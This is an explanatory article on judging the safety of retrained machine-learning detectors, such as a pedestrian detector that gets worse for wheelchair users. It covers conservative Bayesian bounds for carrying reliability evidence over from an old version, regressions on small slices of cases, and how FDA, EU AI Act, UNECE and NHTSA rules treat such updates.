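More recent work tries to make the updating numerical. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses monitors to revise the confidence in individual claims while the system runs. *CUBICS* (2026), which estimates how well a learned component performs in a given situation, notes that monitors usually report only whether a limit has been broken, not how likely a failure is, and that the software may not detect rain or darkness with certainty. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification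 and Assurance Cases* (2025) aims to regenerate the safety case as the system evolves. However, *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) observes that practical applications remain scarce.

For the pedestrian detector, a suitable indicator would be the share of wheelchair users whom the camera misses but the LiDAR detects. The safety case predicts 15%, but the new model's true figure is 25%. Detecting this increase takes about 90 encounters with wheelchair users, given a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing the increase. If 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, a fleet needs to pass about 9,000 pedestrians, which a large fleet could do within a day.

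By then, the cameras would have missed about 23 wheelchair users. The indicator also requires something other than the camera to recognise that a person is in a wheelchair, and it leaves out anyone whom both sensors miss. It can catch a regression that the tests missed, but only after people have been exposed to it.

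## How much evidence from the old model still counts?

A retrained detector has no driving record of its own. Suppose cars with the old detector have had to brake for a pedestrian 30,000 times and never failed. Engineers call each such occasion a demand, and the chance that the system fails on a randomly drawn demand is its probability of failure on demand (pfd). If the old system's pfd were 1 in 10,000, the chance of 30,000 successes in a row would be 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%. We can therefore be 95% confident that its pfd is 1 in 10,000 or lower.

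The calculation assumes that the outcomes of different demands are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who doubts this slightly, for example because the demands may have been unusually easy. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence in the system rises, peaks and eventually falls, because a very long run of successes starts to suggest that the tests were easy. But even if the demands are independent, their outcomes describe only the old model.

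### Reset the count or carry it over?

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts a record of past operation as "proven in use" evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Under that rule, the old model's record no longer counts after retraining. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, call this too strict. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though less than before.

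Engineers who want to count the old system's record as evidence for its replacement often argue that the new system is no worse. French railway law, for instance, requires a change to leave safety "at least equivalent". In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out what engineers can conclude from this argument when they are not quite certain that the new system is no worse.

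In their simplest case, the team knows that the old system's pfd is exactly p. Let c be the team's confidence that the new system is no worse. With probability c, the new pfd is at most p. With probability 1 − c it is higher, and the team has stated nothing that rules out a system that fails every time. The expected pfd, averaged over these possibilities, is therefore at most

c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c

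With p = 0.0001 and c = 0.95, the bound is 0.0501, about 500 times the old pfd, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt. Raising c to 99% still leaves the bound at about 1%. The confidence c must reach 99.99% before the doubt contributes as little as the old pfd.

In the worst case under a bound of 5%, there is a 95% chance that the new system is exactly as good as the old one and a 5% chance that it never works, which the first demand would reveal. The chance of at least one failure in the first 100 demands is then about 6%, compared with 1% for the old system. The bound doesn't mean that the brakes would fail for one pedestrian in 20.

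### What testing the new system adds

This bound comes from conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a complete probability distribution over every value the pfd might have, and updates it as test results arrive. Few assessors can justify a complete prior. The conservative version needs only the few beliefs they can justify, such as c, and uses the prior that gives the worst result among all those consistent with these beliefs.

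Failure-free tests of the new system quickly rule out the worst possibilities. For p = 0.0001 (100 failures per million demands) and c = 0.95, Littlewood and colleagues' formula gives these bounds.

| Failure-free demands on the new system | Worst-case expected failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50,095 |
| 10 | 1,908 |
| 100 | 289 |
| 1,000 | 119 |
| 10,000 | 102 |

A system that always fails can't pass ten tests, so the worst case becomes a system that is bad but could still have passed. After ten tests, that system fails on about 1 demand in 11, and after 1,000 tests, on about 1 in 900. The bound never drops below 100 because the team has claimed only that the new system is no worse than the old one.

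Littlewood and colleagues also consider teams that are less sure about the old system. In the scenarios below, the team is 99% sure that the old pfd is at most 1,000 per million.

| Further beliefs | After 10 tests | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure the new system is no worse | 5,130 | 1,040 | 1,000 |
| 99% sure the new system is no worse | 1,710 | 1,010 | 1,000 |
| 90% sure, and a 50% chance that the old system has no faults | 4,700 | 360 | 37 |
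| 90% sure, and a 95% chance that the old system has no faults | 4,200 | 61 | 6 |

Without any tests, the bound in the top row is about 111,000 per million. The lower rows fall below the floor of 1,000 because a new system that is no worse than a faultless one must also be faultless. This reasoning can work for a simple shutdown program whose code engineers can verify, but it doesn't help with a detector known to miss 5% of pedestrians.

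### Why the old system's distribution is an optimistic start

Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the old system's distribution of possible probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) as the prior for the new system is optimistic after failure-free tests, even if the team is certain that the new system is at least as good as the old one.

Suppose the old system's pfd is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.1. The new system is certainly no worse, and its pfd is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.001. Both then pass 1,000 tests. A pfd of 0.1 would almost certainly have caused a failure, so the old system's pfd is almost certainly 0.0001. But a system with a pfd of 0.001 has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests, so the new system's expected pfd is still 0.00036. The improvement turned a fault that the tests would almost certainly expose into one that they can easily miss.

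In one of the paper's examples, the old system's pfd averages 1,000 per million and the new system is certain to be no worse. The middle column below shows the result of updating the old system's distribution as if it were the new system's.

| Failure-free demands on the new system | Old distribution as the prior | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 470 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 138 |
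| 100,000 | 9 | 26 |

The shortcut does little harm after 1,000 tests, but after 100,000 it makes the new system look three times as reliable as the worst case allows.

### How many new miles does an update cost?

Safety cases often need a confidence level rather than an average. If the team is 95% sure that the old pfd is at most 1 in 10,000, and 95% sure that the new system is no worse, it can be at least 90% sure that the new pfd meets the same limit, because the chance that either claim is wrong is at most 10%. Testing alone would reach 90% confidence after about 23,000 failure-free demands. By this measure, the update loses evidence equivalent to about 7,000 of the original 30,000 demands, even though the worst-case average is much worse. This comparison is loose because it treats the confidence from a test record as a probability, which strictly requires a prior.

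Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how many miles self-driving cars must drive after an update to show that they are safe, counting a thoroughly retrained component as a new version. Their target was 95% confidence that the car causes no more deaths per mile than American drivers, about one per 92 million miles. A standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. If developers are already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than American drivers, perhaps because simple, verified safety systems back up its neural networks, 69 million miles without a death are enough.

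The new version then needs this many miles of its own, also without a death:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, even though the developers know more. The paper's reason for not just assessing the new version from scratch is that the old version's 69 million miles relied on 90% confidence in a hundredfold margin, while the developers have stated only a belief that the new version is no worse. If the same safety systems still back up the networks, the developers may be able to claim the 90% again, but they would have to check, because retraining changes which failures those systems have to catch.

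A longer failure-free record for the old version can lower confidence in the new one. Salako, Strigini and Zhao found this with a similar target, when developers are 95% sure that the new version is better and 90% sure that each version has the hundredfold margin. Confidence in the new version peaks at roughly 500 million failure-free miles with the old one and then declines. The worst-case prior includes a small chance that the old version is superb and the new one just misses the target. Each further failure-free mile makes it more likely that the old version is superb, and eventually that scenario dominates.

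### No worse overall, but worse on a slice

All these calculations use a single pfd for the whole system, which can improve even as the risk to one group rises. Koopman (2023) imagines self-driving cars that halve road deaths while every remaining victim is a pedestrian. Pedestrians would then be in more danger than before.

The night update produced 314 positive flips and 234 negative ones on the 10,000 test pedestrians. If the team had no opinion beforehand about which version was better, it would be more than 99.9% sure from these counts that overall recall hasn't fallen. For wheelchair users, with 4 positive flips and 14 negative ones, the same calculation gives about a 1% probability that recall hasn't fallen.

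High confidence on each slice doesn't guarantee high confidence on all of them. If a team is 99% sure that each of 20 independent slices has not regressed, it is only 82% sure that none has (0.99²⁰). To be 95% sure that none has, it needs to be 99.7% sure of each. Joint confidence is higher if slices tend to improve or worsen together, but a team that is 99% sure of each slice and doesn't know how they are related can claim only 80%.

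The old record also contains much less evidence about each slice. If 1% of the 30,000 demands involved wheelchair users, the record contains 300 successes with them, which support a pfd no better than 1 in 100 at 95% confidence. The evidence for this slice was therefore weak even before retraining. A regression suite can supply some of the missing evidence, but only about detections.

A team can reuse a record slice by slice only if it logged the conditions and software version for each demand. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe such a log, with slices as narrow as dry urban daytime driving at a signalled junction within a certain speed range. They also show that if the log records only that a monitor failed four times, and not how many of those failures were missed dangers and how many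 were false alarms, even a deliberately cautious calculation can be dangerously optimistic.

### When the operating conditions change

A system's pfd is the average of its pfds under different conditions, weighted by how often each condition occurs. It can therefore change even if the model stays the same, and can get worse after the model improves. For example, if the night update halves the pfd at night and leaves the daytime pfd unchanged, but the pfd is still higher at night, the overall pfd will rise if the carmaker then lets its cars drive enough more at night.

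| | Day, per million demands | Night, per million demands | Share of demands at night | Overall, per million demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 400 | 10% | 85 |
| New model, same driving | 50 | 200 | 10% | 65 |
| New model, more night driving | 50 | 200 | 30% | 95 |

The new model is at least as good as the old one in both conditions, but the cars fail on a larger share of demands than before. A team can therefore be wrong to apply the old model's record to the new one, even if it is certain that the new model is no worse.

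Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much old evidence is worth when only the conditions change. In their example, an unchanged car moves from winter to summer driving, and the share of difficult scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, but 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are still worth only about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter driving eventually stops helping. The paper lists retraining among the changes that raise the same problem but leaves system updates for future work.

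### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

An engineer could fairly object that a retrained detector that found 9,479 of 10,000 test pedestrians will not fail on every demand. Salako, Strigini and Zhao expect readers to find some of their worst-case priors absurd, and they offer three possible explanations. The team may know something it hasn't stated, in which case it should state it and recalculate. The reasoning may contain a mistake, or the prior may be an extreme version of a quite plausible possibility.

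The worst-case average falls sharply if the team can also rule out a new pfd more than ten times the old one. For p = 0.0001 and c = 0.95, it drops from 50,095 failures per million demands to 145. Image tests alone can't justify the tenfold limit, because it is a claim about braking. About 3,000 failure-free demands, on a track or in a simulator that has proved realistic, would be good evidence for it, since a system with a pfd of 0.001 would pass them all only 5% of the time.

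Evidence is also needed for c, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no real case where anyone had quantified it. They suggest 0.5 as a cautious value for bug fixes, because programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. Retraining on unchanged data with a new seed would also give about 0.5, since the new model is as likely to be slightly worse as slightly better, so "no worse" is too strict a claim to be useful for a perception model. A team could instead estimate its confidence that the pfd has risen by no more than a tenth and replace p with 1.1p in the formula. That confidence would be higher than c.

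Another form of evidence avoids the odd result that a longer record for the old system lowers confidence in the new one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, assume that the new system is probably no worse, whatever the old system's true probability of failure on demand. Confidence in the new system then grows with the old system's record and, without new tests, approaches the confidence that the new system is no worse. The assumption suits a change such as adding an independent monitor that can also trigger the brakes, because the new system then fails only on demands where the old one would have failed too.

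Retraining doesn't meet that condition, since the night update missed 234 people the old detector had caught. A carmaker could come closer by running both detectors and braking if either one reports a pedestrian. Together they would miss 287 of the 10,000 test pedestrians, all of whom the old detector also missed. But the car would also brake for both detectors' false alarms.

Where such evidence is lacking, a carmaker can at first limit how much driving relies on the new model. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much further a fleet can drive before the chance of an accident exceeds an accepted level. Each stretch of safe driving extends that distance, though a growing fleet covers it in less time. In the 30,000-demand example, the first 100 demands carry the 6% risk of failure calculated above, so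 it makes sense to handle them with a few supervised cars. Those cars also need to encounter the people whom the new model is most likely to detect less reliably than the old one. If 1% of demands involve wheelchair users, the first 100 would probably include only one.

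## Which updates need a regulator's approval?

A team that is satisfied with a retrained model may still need permission to release it. Regulators approve products, so they need a rule for when a changed product counts as a new one, and that rule varies by country and industry. An update might raise average recall but lower it by ten points on a slice that makes up 1% of cases, as the night update did for wheelchair users.

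| Product | Who outside the company reviews an update before release? | Would the drop stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, US | The regulator, if the change is significant and no pre-approved plan covers it | Under a plan, only if the plan sets a limit for that slice |
| High-risk AI systems, EU | In some cases an independent assessor, if the change was unplanned and affects compliance | Unclear, and the duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest |
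| Cars, where UN rules apply | The approval authority, if the update affects an approved system | Only if an approval test covers the slice |
| Cars, US | Nobody at federal level | No, though a recall may follow |

### US medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining can easily be such a change. In December 2022 Congress created an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews and authorises together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts a plan should contain, and the August 2025 edition keeps them. The guidance isn't binding.

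The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The FDA wants only a few, each specific enough to test, with a statement of how often they will happen and whether every hospital will get the same version. Retraining on new data of the same kind qualifies. Retraining on more data from one group of patients so that the manufacturer can offer the device for that group can also qualify, and this is similar to repairing a weak slice. A plan can't change what the device is for.

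The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and install each update. It sets the pass criteria in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers. The tests compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version, so they can catch a decline that builds up over several small updates. If a version fails a criterion, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. The manufacturer may test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. This exception needs care because repeating a test gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck.

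The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, including bias, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. A manufacturer that departs from its plan will probably need a new submission. If it releases the change without one, the FDA can treat the device as illegal to sell.

The FDA wants data that represent patients by sex, age, race and disease severity, including combinations of these. It asks which high-risk subgroups need separate evaluation, how the manufacturer will notice a change in one of them after release, and whether it can return devices to an earlier version. The FDA sets no numerical requirements for subgroups, so manufacturers have to specify in each plan the largest acceptable drop in performance and the number of cases.

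In one of the FDA's examples, the manufacturer of a hospital patient monitor retrains it to raise fewer false alarms, and the new version passes if its sensitivity stays within a stated margin of the original's. A ten-point drop on 1% of the patients who deteriorate lowers overall sensitivity by only 0.1 points, so almost any margin would allow it. A plan that applied a margin to each subgroup could block the update, but only if the test included enough cases from the affected subgroup. The earlier non-inferiority example needed 90 cases for a ten-point margin, and finding 90 in a subgroup this small would take a random sample of about 9,000 deteriorating patients.

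#### A heart-scan program with planned retraining

Caption Health's software uses ultrasound video to estimate ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software*, the company's authorised plan allows four kinds of change, the first of which is training on additional data. Each test set must contain a minimum percentage of new data, and the company may use it only a limited number of times for the same purpose. These rules help prevent test results from becoming less reliable as the company reuses a test set.

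The main accuracy criterion requires the program's typical error, measured against expert readings, to stay below 9.2 percentage points. The authorised version's error was 7.21 points on scans from 186 patients at three hospitals. An update could therefore be somewhat less accurate than the version it replaces and still meet this criterion. The public summary gives only the key criteria, so the full plan may contain stricter ones.

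An overall error limit can miss a large regression on a rare slice. Only two of the 186 scans (1%) came from the Philips EPIQ 7C ultrasound machine. If an update were wrong by 30 points on both and kept an error of 7.21 on the other 184, the overall error would rise only to about 7.8. A 30-point error can make a healthy heart look like a badly failing one. The FDA's summary reports no statistically significant differences between subgroups, including ultrasound machines, but two scans would be very unlikely to reveal one.

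The authorisation created a new class of device, and similar products must now meet its requirements. eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, published as a federal rule in June 2026, requires test data with enough cases from "important cohorts" to calculate a confidence interval for each. These cohorts can include subsets defined by how the image was taken. The label must give a version history, current performance and any subpopulations for which the device may fall short. A manufacturer would therefore have to find and disclose a drop in a cohort it had identified as important. The rule doesn't set a limit on the size of the drop.

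The FDA can also act after release. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Caption Interpretation Auto Ejection Fraction Software* (2021) records that a software design fault caused an earlier version of the heart program to include unintended video frames, which could make its estimates wrong. The company phoned the users of all 15 systems.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act imposes requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants and many medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that it meets them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current definition of a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance or alters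 the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that a system changed in this way counts as new and needs another assessment.

Planned retraining can therefore avoid a new assessment, much as it avoids a new submission under an FDA plan. The recital also exempts systems that keep learning automatically after release, if the provider determined the changes in advance and the assessment covered them.

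If nobody planned the retraining, the outcome depends on whether a ten-point drop on a small slice affects compliance. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and, where appropriate, instructions that state how the system performs on specific groups. A provider that had published 85% recall for wheelchair users would have to correct that figure after the update. A provider that had published only an average could argue that the average improved and the rest of its documents were still accurate. Publishing less detail could make an update easier, which is an unfortunate incentive. The provider's argument is weaker under the recital, which refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, while the definition requires that compliance is affected. But a recital only helps courts interpret the law.

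Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, treats as ambiguous a similar case in which an employer regularly retrains a hiring program on the latest year of applications, and its performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. Schnurr also describes a hospital where one program rates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set alarm thresholds on the ward. A planned update that makes the ratings more accurate for elderly patients probably isn't a substantial modification, but the alarms may get worse because the second program was validated on the old ratings. Patients may be less safe even though neither provider has clearly broken a rule.

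In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on these questions. Its research service, the Joint Research Centre, has discussed measuring how far a modified general-purpose model's behaviour has changed, including by comparing individual answers, which resembles counting churn. The same comparison would also suit a detector.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties may be lighter than planned for some products, because the Commission can limit requirements that duplicate existing product law. Once the duties apply, providers will have to report serious incidents, such as a death. A provider that finds a drop in performance on a test set would not have to report it as an incident.

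Only a few articles of the EU AI Act apply to high-risk AI in cars, because the Act puts vehicle approval law in a separate list of legislation. The Act's definition of a substantial modification therefore doesn't determine whether a carmaker needs approval for a retrained detector. Instead, the Commission has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain future vehicle rules.

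### Cars under UN rules

In the EU, Japan and many other countries, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Much of this approval rests on regulations from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). One of them, *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), covers software updates. Its objective, according to Zastrow's (2021) presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, is to ensure that a vehicle's software complies with the type approval and continues to do so.

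The manufacturer needs a software update management system, a set of procedures that an authority checks. According to the software company itemis, the manufacturer must assess whether each update, over the air or in a workshop, affects the existing approval or requires an extension. An identification number links each approved system to its software versions. Under the amended regulation, updating cars already on the road requires such a number for every approval that the process assesses, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that system, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*.

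The authority approves the procedures, while the manufacturer makes the first judgement about each update. If the approval test for emergency braking uses a dummy of a walking person, the night update would still pass, and the manufacturer could reasonably conclude that the approval is unaffected. That test would not reveal the drop in recall for wheelchair users. A test with a dummy in a wheelchair might, but with only a few runs it could easily miss a ten-point drop.

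UNECE's vehicle forum adopted UN rules for fully driverless cars on 24 June 2026 (Global Issues, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). They include a global technical regulation developed by China, the EU, Britain, the US, Canada and Japan (Xinhua, *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*, 2026). Countries that voted for this regulation must consider adopting it into their own law, but it doesn't bind carmakers directly.

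Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that manufacturers will need audited safety governance over a system's whole life. That should include updates. An auditor could require a company to run a regression suite with slices for vulnerable road users and keep the results. A drop on those slices would then be much more likely to be noticed, but whether it stopped the release would still depend on the company's pass rules, unless the authority had reviewed those too.

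### Cars in the United States

US carmakers don't need federal approval before selling a car or updating its software. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, they certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA acts afterwards if something is wrong. A manufacturer that determines that its vehicles have a safety-related defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and repair them free of charge. For a perception model, the repair is often another software update. Part 573 of the federal regulations sets the five-day deadline, and the reports on Waymo and Tesla cited earlier are named after it.

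A carmaker could therefore find the ten-point drop in testing, release the update and file nothing, as long as it didn't consider the drop a safety defect. It could argue that the update detects more pedestrians overall, but the legal test for a defect isn't whether the new version is better on average, and a defect can endanger only some people. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall itself.

Recalls work best when a fault produces a visible pattern. For example, drivers and school districts could see Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses. If a detector starts missing 25% of wheelchair users instead of 15%, the change is much harder to spot from outside, because other sensors will catch many of the people it misses and few encounters end in a crash. States can add their own controls, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways, but that decision also followed incidents on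 the road.

### Faster fixes or another check?

The main argument for approving updates in advance is speed. A plan requires most of the work of an ordinary FDA submission but saves 60 to 120 days of waiting for each change, according to the consultancy Innolitics' *PCCPs*. Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans a day, 1% of the patients have the disease, and retraining would raise the share it detects from 80% to 85%. The program would then miss 30 to 60 more cases during the wait for review. The wait also gives companies a reason to retrain less often and leave known weaknesses in place.

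Suppose the same update lowers detection by ten points on a slice containing 1% of the patients with the disease. The slice would have about one more missed case every 100 days, while the update would catch about 50 more cases overall in the same period. The fast route is clearly better by total cases detected. But the patients harmed would always come from the same group, and monitoring would be slow to help them. As in the earlier example with wheelchair users, noticing a rise in misses from 15% to 25% takes about 90 cases. This slice would have one case every ten days, so noticing the rise would take about two and a half years, even if doctors eventually learned of every miss.

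Reviewing each update wouldn't necessarily catch the drop either, since the reviewer mostly sees what the manufacturer chose to measure. Plans have an advantage here because the manufacturer must commit to its margins before it knows the results, so it can't decide afterwards that a ten-point drop among wheelchair users is tolerable.

The argument against approving a change plan in advance is that the regulator has to judge updates that don't exist yet. The plan can protect only the slices it names. The manufacturer then tests its own updates, and the FDA doesn't intend to re-examine changes made under a plan when it reviews a later submission. One safeguard against drift is that a manufacturer seeking clearance by claiming equivalence to an earlier device with a plan must compare its device with the version of that earlier device that existed before any planned changes. Schnurr points out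 that EU providers also have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the initial assessment, since a broad one means fewer reviews later.

Customers could provide some protection against regressions if they saw the results for each slice and could refuse an update. The FDA asks manufacturers whether users will be able to refuse. But Caption Health plans to run a single version across the United States and follows up with customers until they install the latest one, so a hospital whose ultrasound machine worked better with the old version would still be under pressure to switch.
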